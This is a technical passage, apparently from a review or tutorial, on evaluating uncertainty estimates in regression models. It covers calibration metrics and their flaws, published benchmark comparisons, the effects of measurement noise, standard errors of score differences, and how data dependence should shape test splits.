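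Rank correlations ignore scale, so a developer who used them to choose a method would still have to check the size of its σs against held-out measurements. Methods tended to rank higher when the simulated functions came from a family similar to their assumptions, although the best and worst methods were the same for all three families.

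## Comparisons of models and metrics on real data sets

Real data sets do not include the true σ, so researchers usually have to test a metric on them by comparing it with other metrics. Wibbeke and colleagues compared 13 metrics on 26 data sets. Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues had preferred the quantile-based calibration error after a smaller comparison on simulated data.

Sixteen of the 26 data sets are real. They come from a public repository, cover subjects such as concrete strength and power-plant output, and contain between 164 and 34,941 cases. The other ten come from smooth mathematical functions without noise and contain 1,000 cases each. For every data set, the researchers trained an ensemble of five small neural networks on 70% of the cases and tested it on the rest.

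The metrics include several that earlier sections have described: RMSE, sharpness, NLL, CRPS, the interval score, coverage, the quantile-based calibration error and ENCE. The others are:

- Pinball loss, a proper score for individual quantiles.
- ECPE, the average gap between stated and observed coverage over several interval levels.
- QCE, the gap between stated and observed coverage at one level, calculated within bins of similar σ.
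- UCE, which compares squared errors with variances in bins, as ENCE does, but without dividing by the variance.
- CWC, the coverage width-based criterion, which combines the coverage of prediction intervals with their width.

### How CWC works

Let W be the average width of the 95% intervals divided by the range of the measurements, and let C be the observed coverage. If C is at least 0.95, CWC equals W. If C is lower,

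CWC = W × [1 + exp(η(0.95 − C))]

where η sets the severity of the penalty. Wibbeke and colleagues use η = 50. Suppose part lengths span 40 mm and σ is 1 mm, so the intervals are 3.92 mm wide and W is 0.098. CWC is then 0.098 at 95% coverage, 0.36 at 93% and 1.29 at 90%.

CWC is not a proper score. It at least doubles as soon as coverage drops below 95%. A perfectly calibrated model will have an observed coverage below 95% in about half of all test sets, so its CWC can double by chance. A model that overstates every σ by 10% covers 97% of the measurements and is penalised only for the extra width, so CWC favours some overstatement. Because the penalty multiplies the width, intervals of zero width also get a perfect score of zero, even if they contain no measurements.

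### Should metrics rank data sets alike?

Wibbeke and colleagues reason that a good model should score well on every metric, so consistent metrics should rank the data sets in the same order. They ranked the data sets by each metric and calculated the rank correlations between metrics. On the real data, RMSE, sharpness, NLL, CRPS, the interval score and pinball loss gave similar rankings. The quantile-based calibration error, ECPE, QCE and, less closely, ENCE formed another group. Some correlations between the two groups were moderately negative. For one data set, the ensemble appeared highly reliable on the first group of metrics but worst of all on the calibration metrics.

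The two groups of metrics can disagree without either being wrong, because they measure different things. Suppose a model for short parts has errors of 0.1 mm but states σ = 0.05 mm, and a model for long parts has errors of 3 mm and states σ = 3 mm. The NLL is −0.08 for the short parts and 2.52 for the long ones, so the overconfident model scores far better on NLL, but its ENCE is 100%, against 0% for the other model. Its NLL is lower because short parts are easier to predict, and its ENCE is higher because its σ is half what it should be. As explained earlier, log-likelihoods are comparable only between models tested on the same measurements, and ranking data sets by NLL violates that restriction.

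Agreement with other metrics also does not show that a metric works. Sharpness uses no labels, so it cannot detect miscalibration. It still ranked the data sets much as the NLL and CRPS did, probably because data sets with large errors also tend to have large σs.

On the ten noise-free functions, the negative correlations disappeared except for those involving ENCE, which ranked the data sets in roughly the opposite order to most other metrics. Chance may partly explain this, since 300 test cases in ten bins leave about 30 per bin, and with so few, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ENCE of roughly 10%. Wibbeke and colleagues still recommend ENCE, so their case for it has to rest on their other experiments.

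### Recalibration and deliberate faults

In the third study, they recalibrated the 16 real-data ensembles with four methods, including Levi and colleagues' single scaling factor and Kuleshov and colleagues' quantile method. They counted a metric as changed only if it moved by more than 3%. They give no overall count of disagreements, but for nearly every combination of data set and method, at least one metric improved and another got worse. A developer could therefore choose a metric afterwards that makes almost any recalibration look successful. The proper scores often moved by less than 3%, while the calibration metrics changed more, in both directions.

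The fourth study, by Wibbeke and colleagues, is the most informative because they knew which faults the predictions contained. They generated artificial predictions for the real measurements, with errors that matched the predicted σs, and then introduced faults. When they multiplied every σ by 0.9, the calibration metrics almost always detected the fault, but the proper scores generally did not. They conclude that the NLL is largely insensitive to changes in σ alone.

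The 3% threshold explains much of this result. The table shows the expected effect of the same fault on a calibrated Gaussian model with σ = 1 mm. ENCE is computed with 50 cases per bin, and CWC with the earlier 40 mm range.

| Metric | Correct σ | σ × 0.9 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLL (nats) | 1.419 | 1.431 | +0.8% |
| CRPS (mm) | 0.564 | 0.566 | +0.3% |
| ENCE | 8% | 13% | +62% |
| CWC | 0.098 | 0.44 | +350% |

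All four metrics get worse, but only ENCE and CWC cross the threshold. A percentage change in the NLL is not meaningful, because it depends on the units. The same fault changes the NLL by 0.2% when the units are metres. A fairer test would compare each change with its own sampling error.

Another fault was to multiply every predicted mean by 0.9. The NLL usually worsened, but the other proper scores often improved, which Wibbeke and colleagues count as a mistake. The improvement may have been real, because they had drawn each prediction from a Gaussian centred on the actual measurement. Such predictions scatter too widely, so shrinking them can bring them closer to the measurements. If a part measures 20 mm and the Gaussian's standard deviation σ is 6 mm, the mean squared error is 36 mm². Multiplying the predictions by 0.9 introduces a bias of 2 mm but reduces the standard deviation to 5.4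 mm, so the mean squared error falls to 4 + 29.2 = 33.2 mm². This shrinking reduces the mean squared error whenever the measurement is less than 4.4σ from zero.

The way they generated σ may also have favoured some metrics. They added random noise to a smooth function and replaced any negative result with a tiny positive constant, which happens in about one case in six where the function is lowest. The predictions in these cases are almost exact and have a σ close to zero, so changing their means by 10% produces enormous standardised errors. The NLL, ENCE and CWC are all very sensitive to such errors.

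In the most complex test, the researchers multiplied the means by factors from 0.9 to 1.1 and the σs by factors from 1.1 to 0.9. CWC, ENCE, UCE and the NLL showed that this made the predictions worse on nearly all data sets, but the quantile-based calibration error, ECPE and QCE wrongly showed an improvement on about half of them. These last three metrics had also agreed closely in the earlier rankings.

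Over 100 repetitions of this test, CWC was the most stable metric, and ENCE was slightly more reliable than UCE. Detection was least reliable on the two smallest data sets, with 164 and 206 cases. Wibbeke and colleagues suggest using at least 500 to 1,000 cases, or about 100 per bin. They prefer ENCE overall because it checks several levels of σ, whereas CWC checks only one interval level and needs a value for η. ENCE needs a number of bins, although they describe it as free of such settings. Using 7 or 15 bins instead of 10 made little difference in their tests.

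ENCE is useful for finding the levels at which σ is wrong. But given the 3% threshold, the benchmark is weak evidence for preferring ENCE to the NLL, and it does not remove the objections to CWC.

### Better means or better uncertainties?

Benchmarks that compare models have a different problem, which is that a model can win on log-likelihood just by predicting the mean more accurately. Suppose two models each use a constant σ equal to their own RMSE. The difference in their log-likelihoods is then

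gain = log(RMSE₁ / RMSE₂)

An RMSE that is 10% lower is worth 0.11 nats, although neither model can tell an easy case from a hard one.

Gal and Ghahramani introduced Monte Carlo dropout in 2016 and compared it with earlier approximate Bayesian methods on ten data sets, a benchmark that many later papers reused. Dropout had the better test log-likelihood, but it also had the lower RMSE on nine of the ten data sets. Its σs may have been better too, but we cannot tell from the log-likelihoods alone, because they depend on both the predicted means and the σs.

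The remedy is to report RMSE, log-likelihood and calibration together, both with the σs as supplied and after multiplying all of a model's σs by one factor fitted on separate recalibration data. If the recalibration and test data have the same mean z², rescaling lowers the NLL by

½(mean z² − 1) − ½ log(mean z²)

The remaining difference does not come from σs that are all too small or too large by the same factor. The constant-σ baseline described earlier then separates the effect of accuracy from the effect of varying σ. The following figures are for two invented models of part length.

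| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE (mm) | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Mean z² as supplied | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| NLL as supplied | 2.18 | 2.05 |
| NLL after rescaling | 2.03 | 2.05 |
| NLL with the same means and a constant σ | 2.11 | 2.01 |

Model B has the better RMSE and NLL as supplied. After the σs are rescaled, model A has a slightly better NLL despite its larger errors. Its varying σs improve NLL by 0.08 nats over a constant σ, whereas model B's worsen it by 0.04. Model A is therefore the better choice for deciding which parts to measure again, and model B is better if only the lengths are needed. Reporting ENCE before and after rescaling would help show whether the σs are too small at some levels and too large at others, which a single scaling factor cannot correct.

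### Molecules

Chemists have taken a particular interest in these comparisons because they often use predictions to decide which compounds to make or test next. Scalia, Grambow and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Scalable Uncertainty Estimation Methods for DNN-Based Molecular Property Prediction*, introduced the uncertainty dispersion c_v to chemistry, using the definition from Levi and colleagues. They used it to check that a model had not improved its calibration by making its σs more alike, and did not treat a high c_v as a merit in itself.

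They predicted the formation enthalpies of 131,722 small organic molecules, using 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. They compared Monte Carlo dropout with an ensemble and a bootstrap of 15 networks each. The mean absolute error was 0.97 kcal/mol for dropout, 0.74 for the ensemble and 0.89 for the bootstrap. The table gives results for the epistemic part of σ alone and for the total σ. "Error ratio" is the error over all molecules divided by the error over the most confident predictions, so a higher value means σ is better at identifying accurate predictions.

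| Method | Part of σ | ENCE | Error ratio | c_v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | Epistemic | 4,002% | 1.7 | 0.97 |
| Dropout | Total | 395% | 2.6 | 0.49 |
| Ensemble | Epistemic | 65% | 6.7 | 0.74 |
| Ensemble | Total | 34% | 7.4 | 0.67 |
| Bootstrap | Epistemic | 31% | 6.9 | 0.74 |
| Bootstrap | Total | 25% | 6.9 | 0.71 |

Dropout's epistemic uncertainties varied a lot from molecule to molecule and had the highest c_v, but they were the worst estimates. The errors were typically about 40 times larger than stated, and σ was poor at identifying the accurate predictions. Scalia and colleagues wanted c_v for comparisons like the one between the ensemble and the bootstrap. The bootstrap had the lower ENCE for total uncertainty and a slightly higher c_v, so its better calibration did not come from making σ more uniform. However, its predictions were less accurate than the ensemble's.

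A model with a constant σ can be hard to outperform. Fredsgaard, Andersen and Schmidt (2026), in *Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification on TDC ADMET*, compared eleven methods on 22 data sets covering drug absorption, distribution, metabolism, excretion and toxicity. Nine of these are regression tasks. They grouped similar molecules and never divided a group between training and test data. They repeated five-fold cross-validation over ten such partitions and five random seeds, giving 250 scores per method and data set. They also recalibrated every method on separate data before testing it.

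For regression, the researchers scored 90% intervals with the interval score and ranked the methods from 1 to 11 on each data set. An ensemble of ten networks with Monte Carlo dropout had the best average rank, 2.7. LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, came third with 3.6, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant. LightGBM also ranked first outright on three of the nine data sets. Yet it produced only point predictions, so the researchers supplied one constant σ per model. For four data sets, σ applied to the logarithm of the target, so it represented a roughly constant percentage error.

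A single neural network with the same kind of constant σ came last, with an average rank of 10.3. Both models gave easy and hard molecules the same σ, so the gap between them must come from the quality of their predictions and the shape of their errors. Accuracy therefore affected the ranking here too, even though every method had been recalibrated.

The study also contains a cleaner test of varying σ. Monte Carlo dropout used the same trained network as the single-network model but averaged 30 predictions and included their spread in σ. Its average rank for intervals was 5.7, compared with 10.3 for the single-network model. Across all 22 data sets the two had similar ranks for accuracy, 7.9 and 8.7, so most of the improvement in the intervals probably came from σ. However, with only nine data sets, this difference in interval rank would not be significant after the study's correction for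 55 comparisons.

Fredsgaard and colleagues then checked how often a smaller experiment would have given the same result. With one random seed and one test fold, the method with the best average interval-score rank matched the full study's only 39% of the time. Five-fold cross-validation reproduced the full ranking more closely than five random seeds on one fold, which give the same number of test scores. Many published comparisons, including the molecular one by Scalia and colleagues, use a single split, so small differences between their leading methods deserve little weight.

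### Magnets

A model's σs can be badly calibrated and still rank its errors well. *Modelling magnetic material properties with uncertainty-aware neural networks* (Wager, Moustafa and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. It compares three models that predict the Curie temperature, above which a material loses its permanent magnetism, on ten random splits of a public data set. The coverage gap in the table is the average difference between stated and observed coverage over many interval levels.

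| Model | RMSE (K) | Typical σ (K) | Coverage gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 123 | 159 | 0.10 |
| Random forests | 125 | 45 | 0.25 |
| Dropout network | 156 | 123 | 0.04 |

The researchers used the error curve from AUSE to test how well σ ranked the errors. The curve should fall as the most uncertain cases are removed. It fell most steeply for the random forests, whose σs were the worst calibrated, and least steeply for the Gaussian process, whose σs were much better calibrated.

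Wager and colleagues judge the dropout network's σs to be the best overall because its coverage gap is small. But the random forests had a much lower RMSE, and multiplying their σs by about 2.8 would bring the typical σ up to the size of the errors without changing how the cases rank by σ. They mention that recalibration might help the forests, which could well have been the best choice after this correction. The network's results also show why one calibration measure is not enough. Its RMSE is 27% larger than its typical σ despite the small coverage gap, probably because a few very large errors raise the RMSE but hardly affect coverage.

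A more serious failure appears in the same paper's predictions for neodymium-iron-boron magnets. The data consist of 1,519 measurements on about 300 compositions at up to five temperatures. The Gaussian process was the most accurate model for both predicted properties, explaining 93% of the variance in magnetisation and 97% in the anisotropy field, which measures how strongly a magnet resists a change in its direction of magnetisation. Yet its average error rose as the researchers removed the cases with the largest σs, so a user who chose the most confident predictions would have got ones that were less accurate than average. The paper gives no coverage gap for these magnets, so it is unclear whether a calibration check over the whole test set would have revealed a problem.

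The random forests ranked the errors better for both properties. The dropout network ranked them convincingly only for the anisotropy field. Its results are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose its design partly for its steep error curve in the same repeated train-test experiments. They also cite that curve to call the network "very well-calibrated" for the anisotropy field, but multiplying every σ by ten would leave the curve unchanged, so it cannot show calibration.

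### Do better scores lead to better decisions?

Ranking errors well and stating the right σ both matter because someone will act on the predictions. Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, asked which metrics rank models in the order of their value for decisions. One of their examples is a user who can either accept a prediction or abstain, for instance by passing the case to an expert. An accepted prediction costs its squared error, and abstaining costs a fixed amount λ. The user accepts the prediction if σ² is at most λ, so

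cost(λ) = (y − μ)² if σ² ≤ λ, and λ otherwise

If λ is 2 mm², the user would accept a predicted part length with σ = 1 mm but measure the part again if σ = 1.5 mm.

A benchmark has to allow for many possible values of λ. If it weights each value by 1/λ² and ignores values below some small limit ε, which must also be lower than every σ², the total cost is

∫ cost(λ)/λ² dλ = (y − μ)²/σ² + log σ² − log ε

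Apart from constants, this is twice the Gaussian NLL. The NLL therefore does correspond to a family of decisions, but it gives the most weight to very small values of λ. Schneider and colleagues call this weighting pathological because it mainly represents users who can abstain with almost no penalty. That is debatable, since less is at stake when λ is small, and each doubling of λ below σ² contributes the same amount to the total. But the weighting poorly suits a user whose penalty for abstaining lies in a narrow range.

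Calibration errors do not correspond to any weighting of these decisions. The total loss is a sum over cases, so the benefit of improving one prediction does not depend on the others. Calibration errors lack this property because an overconfident prediction can cancel an underconfident one. The same reasoning applies to ENCE, which averages the cases in each bin. Squared error corresponds only to a user who never abstains.

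Schneider and colleagues propose choosing a plausible range of costs and averaging the resulting losses directly. For abstention, they centred the range on about 10% of the variance of the labels. They tested ten regression models on five data sets. For abstention and for choosing the few most promising candidates from a large set, most of the usual metrics ranked the models in an order only weakly related to their value for the decision. The proposed metrics did best, as expected, because the researchers had designed them for these decisions.

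In a case study on wind power, a wind farm operator sells electricity a day ahead and risks a penalty if the farm produces more or less than it sold, so it pays to bid only when the forecast is certain enough. The researchers compared each metric's ranking of the models with the models' ranking by earnings, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

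| Metric | Median τ | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| NLL | −0.16 | −0.47 to 0.25 |
| Squared error | 0.09 | −0.47 to 0.64 |
| Coverage-based calibration error | −0.24 | −0.51 to 0.12 |
| Proposed metric for abstention | 0.16 | −0.16 to 0.38 |
| Proposed metric for choosing candidates | 0.16 | −0.11 to 0.42 |

The log-likelihood did not predict earnings. In a random pair of models, the one with the better log-likelihood would have earned more only about 42% of the time. The one that scored better on the proposed metrics would have earned more about 58% of the time, which is still unreliable, and all the ranges include zero. An operator with past forecasts and prices would do better to replay the bids with each model and compare the earnings.

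## Noise, dependence and sample size in the held-out measurements

The checks described so far compare predictions with held-out measurements as if each measurement were exact and unrelated to the others. In practice, measurements contain instrument error and often come in clusters from the same patient, place or week. Either problem can make a correct model look wrong or a poor one look good.

### Adding the instrument's error to σ²

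A gauge returns a part's true length t plus an error e:

y = t + e

Suppose the model predicts t with variance σ², and the gauge's error averages zero, has variance τ² and is independent of the model's error. The difference y − μ then has variance σ² + τ², so the standardised error is

z = (y − μ) / √(σ² + τ²)

The log-likelihood must use the same total variance. In *An accuracy-runtime trade-off comparison of scalable Gaussian process approximations for spatial data*, Rambelli and Sigrist (2025) use σ² alone on simulated data, where they know the true values, but add the estimated noise variance on real measurements.

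Suppose σ and τ are both 1 mm and both correct. The squared errors then average 2 mm². If the evaluator leaves out τ², the mean z² is 2 and the 95% intervals cover only 83% of the measurements, so a correct model looks overconfident.

The same mistake can reverse a ranking. A second model with σ = 2 mm, twice the correct value, scores 0.06 nats per measurement higher than the correct model when τ² is omitted, but 0.16 nats lower when it is included. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) describes this general tendency of noisy measurements to make scores favour more dispersed forecasts. *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations* (2018) also warns that noise can lead an evaluator to pick the wrong forecast.

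If the predictive distribution is not Gaussian, the evaluator can add simulated gauge errors to draws from it and score the resulting distribution. *Properization* (2018) shows that this keeps the CRPS proper when the noise is independent and additive with a known distribution. It also shows that an earlier modification of the CRPS for noisy observations is not proper. Even with a proper score, the scores of models tested with different gauges are not comparable. For example, a correct model with σ = 1 mm scores 0.23 nats better with a gauge error of 0.5 mm than with one of 1 mm.

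Before adding τ², the evaluator has to find out whether σ² already includes it. A network trained on readings from the same gauge usually learns the total variance, because its training errors included the gauge's errors. Adding τ² again would lower the mean z² in the example from 1 to 0.67 and make the model look underconfident.

Noise also distorts calibration at each level of σ. Suppose a model correctly states σ = 0.5 mm for half the parts and 3 mm for the rest, and the gauge error is 1 mm. The RMSE against the readings is 1.12 mm in the first group and 3.16 mm in the second. If the predicted variance leaves out τ², the ENCE is 65%, almost all of it from the parts the model predicts best. Recalibrating on these readings would replace 0.5 mm with 1.12 mm, which is the correct uncertainty for the next reading but far too large for the true length.

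All this requires knowing τ. If the evaluator believes τ is 1 mm but it is actually 1.2 mm, a model that correctly states σ as 1 mm gets a mean z² of 1.22. It would get the same value if τ were 1 mm and the correct σ were 1.2 mm. Pernot warns that failed checks are hard to interpret for this reason when uncertainty in the reference values is large. Measuring some parts twice helps, since the difference between two independent readings has variance 2τ², but it does not reveal an error common to all readings, such as a gauge that always reads 0.5 mm too high. The same difficulty arises in classification, where *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes that calibration checks usually treat held-out labels as the truth. The noise probabilities are also usually unknown, so the paper's method includes the error in estimating them.

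### How noise hides differences between models

Correct scoring removes the bias but not the loss of information. Suppose τ = 1 mm and a model states σ = 0.3 mm where 0.1 mm is correct. Its stated total variance is 1.09 mm² and the true one is 1.01 mm². With r² = 1.09/1.01, the earlier formula for the price of a wrong σ gives

log r + 1/(2r²) − ½ = 0.0014 nats

A threefold error in σ therefore costs almost nothing. The difference between the two log-likelihoods also varies from part to part, with a standard deviation of (1 − 1/r²)/√2, or 0.052 nats. The expected gap equals two standard errors when

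n = (2 × 0.052 / 0.0014)² ≈ 5,400

using unrounded values. Even then, about half of all test sets would show a gap of less than two standard errors. An 80% chance of exceeding that threshold takes about 10,800 independent measurements.

A better gauge changes the picture completely:

| Gauge error τ (mm) | Loss from stating 0.3 instead of 0.1 (nats) | Measurements for a gap of two standard errors |
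|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 0.072 | 77 |
| 0.5 | 0.016 | 410 |
| 1 | 0.0014 | 5,400 |

Averaging four independent readings of each part reduces τ from 1 mm to 0.5 mm. The comparison then needs about 410 parts and 1,640 readings, less than a third of the readings needed with one per part. When the noise is much larger than σ, repeating readings can be a better use of effort than measuring new parts.

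In a real example from cosmology, Karim, Speagle and Hložek (2026), in *Model Predictive Scoring Shows Specific BAO Observations (not SNIa) Drives $w_0w_a$ Tension*, compared the standard model of the universe, in which dark energy is constant, with one in which it changes over time. The DESI galaxy survey had reported a preference of 2.8 to 4.2 standard deviations for changing dark energy. Karim and colleagues instead tested which model better predicts unseen data. They divided the survey's 13 distance measurements into seven blocks by redshift, which indicates how long ago the light was emitted. They then scored each block with models fitted to the remaining data.

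The scores depended mainly on measurement uncertainty and less on uncertainty about the models' parameters. Over all seven blocks, the model with changing dark energy scored only 1.0 to 2.0 nats better than the other model, depending on which supernova catalogue the models also used. All of this advantage came from one block. Without that block, the total difference ranged from 0.04 nats in favour of changing dark energy to 0.27 nats against it. The most anomalous block barely affected the comparison, because both models' predictions for it were off by about the same amount.

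A shared measurement error can distort a model comparison, as the supernovae show. In one catalogue, the nearest supernovae alone favoured dark energy that changes over time by 6.4 nats. After astronomers recalibrated the catalogue's brightness measurements, this fell to 3.5 nats. Adding an independent τ² to each supernova would not have accounted for such an error, because the error shifts many measurements in the same direction.

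### The standard error of a difference

Whether a gap between two models could be due to chance depends on how much it varies between measurements. For each measurement, take the difference in log-likelihood:

dᵢ = log p_A(yᵢ) − log p_B(yᵢ)

The estimated gap is the average d̄, and its standard error is

SE = √[ Σ (dᵢ − d̄)² / (n(n − 1)) ]

Papers that report the sum over measurements multiply both d̄ and SE by n.

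The standard deviation must be computed on the difference between the two models' scores, because both models are scored against the same noisy measurements. If the gauge misreads a part by 3 mm, both scores fall sharply, but their difference hardly changes. In the example with τ = 1 mm, each model's log-likelihood has a standard deviation of about 0.7 nats, compared with 0.052 nats for the difference. An evaluator who combined the two models' standard errors as if they were independent would need about 1.9 million measurements instead of 5,400.

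The individual dᵢ are also worth checking. If one case supplies the whole difference and the others contribute zero, the formula gives a standard error exactly equal to the difference, regardless of its size or the number of cases. The cosmology result comes close to this. Karim and colleagues advise against estimating an error by leaving out one block at a time, because with only seven blocks, one can dominate the result.

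This standard error applies to two fixed models. Determining which training method is better also requires retraining the models on different data. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) distinguishes two bootstraps for the components of a score: one refits only the recalibration step, and the other also refits the model on resampled training data.

### When cross-validation makes the error estimate unreliable

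When data are scarce, many researchers use cross-validation instead of a separate test set. They leave out part of the data, fit the model to the rest, score the part left out, and repeat until every measurement has been scored. Each measurement is also used to train the other fits, so the dᵢ are no longer independent, and no estimator of their variance is unbiased in general.

Sivula, Magnusson and colleagues (2020) examined how much this matters in *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison*. They simulated 2,000 data sets for each setting, with 16 to 1,024 observations, and compared two linear models, one with an extra input. Since they knew the true distribution, they could check the estimated gap in predictive performance against the actual one.

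The usual standard error worked well when the models clearly differed and there was enough data. Sivula and colleagues identify three situations in which it does not:

- **The models make similar predictions.** The standard error is usually too small, and the error in the estimated gap is skewed. If the extra input has no effect, the skewness remains however large the data set is. The data sets on which cross-validation most favours a model also tend to be those on which its actual advantage is smallest.
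- **The models fit badly because of outliers.** One observation shifted by 20 standard deviations biased the estimated gap, sometimes enough to reverse its sign.
- **There are fewer than about 100 observations.** Small differences are then impossible to detect reliably, and the requirement grows when the models are similar or slightly wrong.

A Bayesian bootstrap, which reweights the dᵢ at random, did no better than the usual formula. Similar models are the least worrying case in practice, since choosing the wrong one makes little difference to predictive performance. Outliers are more serious, and Sivula and colleagues recommend checking and improving the models before comparing them. With a separate test set of independent measurements, the ordinary standard error is valid for large n, but a few extreme dᵢ can still make it misleading.

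Computation is another source of error in Bayesian cross-validation. The predictive density averages over the parameter values that remain plausible after fitting, and software approximates this average with a finite number of random draws. In *When can we trust Bayesian cross-validation computation?*, Vehtari and Bockting (2026) tested several methods 100 times each on up to 37 combinations of models and data sets.

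Brute force means refitting the model for every omitted part of the data, and researchers usually treat its result as exact. It was accurate in 18 of 19 combinations where the model suited the data and no omitted part had extreme influence. In other combinations, it sometimes understated the total log-likelihood badly, by as much as 78 nats. When a measurement lies far out in its predictive distribution, only a few rare draws give it a noticeable density. Most runs don't include those draws, so the logarithm of the average density is too low. The same error reached about 48 nats when the researchers left out whole groups of up to 120 observations.

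A faster method fits the model once and reweights the draws to approximate each refit. A diagnostic called Pareto-k̂ measures how heavily the result depends on a few large weights. The method was accurate when k̂ was at most 0.7 for every omitted part, but above that it could overstate the log-likelihood by hundreds of nats. Karim and colleagues used this method. For the nearest supernovae in the recalibrated catalogue, k̂ was 0.75, so the 3.5-nat figure given above is uncertain.

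Vehtari and Bockting make each method estimate the error of its own total, including the likely bias. They trust a brute-force result only if its predicted error is below 1 nat. This rule rejected every run in the cases with large errors, but also nearly all runs in two cases where brute force was accurate. They recommend starting with the method that needs little computation and moving to more demanding ones only if it fails its checks. Sometimes changing the model is the better remedy. On one data set of cockroach counts, the main methods all failed with a model that allowed too little variation, but each came within about 1 nat of the reference with a more flexible one.

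### Leakage and dependence

When test cases resemble training cases, the test is too easy, a problem researchers call leakage. Separately, test cases that resemble one another contain less information than the same number of independent cases.

Leakage can make σ too small for new data. Suppose each batch of parts has its own offset from the predicted length. The offsets have a standard deviation of 1 mm, and parts within a batch vary with a further standard deviation of 0.5 mm. A random split puts parts from every batch in both the training and test sets, so the model learns the offsets and correctly predicts σ = 0.5 mm for the test parts, giving a mean z² of 1. For parts from a new batch, whose offset it has not learned, the model predicts the same σ, but the errors have a standard deviation of 1.12 mm. The mean z² is then 5, and the 95% intervals cover only 62% of the parts. Recalibrating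 on data from the same random split would not help, because the fitted factor would be 1.

The loss of information among the test cases has a simple formula if there are m measurements in each group and the differences dᵢ within a group have correlation ρ:

effective n = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With 50 readings from each of 100 patients and ρ = 0.3, the 5,000 readings carry as much information as about 320 independent ones, and the ordinary standard error is too small by a factor of four. Averaging the dᵢ within each patient and calculating the standard error from the 100 averages corrects this. When groups differ in size, it also changes the quantity being estimated. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) points out that pooling all records gives more weight to groups with many records, whereas averaging by group gives each group equal weight.

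### Splitting by group, place and time

A split by group keeps all of a group's cases together, in either the training set or the test set. In medicine, the group is usually a patient, and leaving out one patient at a time tests how well the model predicts for new patients. Chemists often group molecules by scaffold, the core structure that related compounds share. A split by date is another option for a model meant for future compounds. *Benchmarking graph-based models for in-silico toxicity prediction in drug discovery* (2026) uses random, scaffold and time splits, and explains that random splits inflate performance because similar molecules end up in both sets.

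Spatial splits keep neighbouring sites together, often with an empty buffer around the test area. *Interpolation of GEDI Biomass Estimates with Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) maps forest biomass and excludes training tiles next to the test tiles. In *Estimating the Prediction Performance of Spatial Models via Spatial k-Fold Cross Validation*, Pohjankukka, Pahikkala and colleagues (2017) found that ordinary cross-validation gave performance estimates up to 40% more optimistic than spatial cross-validation in three real applications. In simulations, *Assessing the performance of spatial cross-validation approaches* (2023) got the best performance estimates by leaving out blocks of adjacent sites and adding buffers.

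Test sites can also be too far from the training sites. *Challenges in data-based geospatial modeling for environmental research and practice* (2023) describes a comparison in which ordinary cross-validation overstated the accuracy of maps made from clustered samples, but some spatial schemes severely understated it. A large buffer around the test sites forces the model to extrapolate, even if in use it will only fill small gaps between known sites. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (2026) therefore compares the distances from test sites to their nearest training sites with the distances from places on the map to their nearest training sites. A random split makes the test too easy when the test sites are much closer to training sites than the places on the map are. When the original samples are spread randomly over the whole map, the two distances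 are similar and a random split is reasonable.

A model that will be used both near its training data and far from it needs a separate test set for each case. Rambelli and Sigrist do this in their simulations, with one test set scattered among the training sites and another in a quarter of the map with no training data.

For time series, the usual method trains on data up to some date, predicts the period after it, then moves the date forward and repeats. A random split would let the model use Tuesday's and Thursday's readings to predict Wednesday's, which is a fair test of filling gaps but not of forecasting. Sivula and colleagues note that the scores from successive dates are not fully comparable, because later predictions come from models with more training data, and that the dependence between the scores needs further study.

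Few studies measure how the split affects σ as well as accuracy. *Uncertainty Quantification Using Neural Networks for Molecular Property Prediction* (2020) compares random and scaffold splits using the miscalibration area of the calibration curve. On one data set, six methods based on a graph neural network had areas several times larger for the scaffold split than for any random split. Rank correlations between σ and the error changed less, so σ could still help sort the molecules by likely error even where its size was wrong. Two other methods, which fed the network's learned features into a Gaussian process or a random forest, often had a smaller area for the scaffold split. Recalibrating the σs, which the study did not do, might have narrowed the differences.

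One scaffold split is not enough to measure the effect of scaffold splitting. *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (2026) repeated a classification task with ten scaffold splits. Coverage for the rarer class averaged 61.3%, compared with 64.8% for random splits, but ranged from 38% to 80% across the individual scaffold splits.

Dependence also undermines methods that guarantee coverage. Split conformal prediction sets the width of its intervals from errors on a recalibration set. Its guarantee assumes that those errors and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Sen and Saha (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Spatially Dependent Data via Sequential Whitening*, explain that this assumption can fail when errors at nearby sites are related. Their method restores exact coverage if the assumed pattern of dependence is right and the errors have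 a suitable distribution. They also provide a diagnostic for regions where coverage may fall short.

### Scoring correlated predictions together

Scoring each measurement separately does not test whether a model predicts the correlations between errors, so two models that differ only in those correlations get identical scores. The difference matters when a decision depends on a total. If the lengths of ten parts each have a standard deviation of 1 mm, the length of the stack has a standard deviation of 3.2 mm when the errors are independent and 9.1 mm when every pair has a correlation of 0.8.

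A joint score uses the density of all the measurements at once. For a Gaussian with covariance matrix K, which holds the variances on its diagonal and the covariances elsewhere, it is

NLL = ½ [ n log(2π) + log |K| + (y − μ)ᵀ K⁻¹ (y − μ) ]

The last product is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which replaces the sum of the z². Suppose a model predicts the lengths of two parts with σ = 1 mm for each and a correlation of 0.8. If the first part turns out 1 mm longer than predicted, the conditional prediction for the second is 0.8 mm longer than before, with a standard deviation of 0.6 mm. An error of +1 mm on the second part is then a third of a standard deviation from the conditional prediction, while an error of −1 mm is three standard deviations from it. The squared distance is 1.1 in the first case and 10 in the second, and the joint NLL is 1.9 and 6.3. Scoring the parts separately ignores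 the correlation and gives a total NLL of 2.8 in both cases.

If the model is right, the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution with n degrees of freedom, so it should be close to n. *Kernel Model Validation* (Graziani and Ngom, 2025) tested this on a Gaussian process that assumed a very smooth curve when the true curve was rough. The predicted mean stayed fairly close to 80 held-out points, but the squared distance was 129. A correct model would reach or exceed that value only about once in 2,300 tests.

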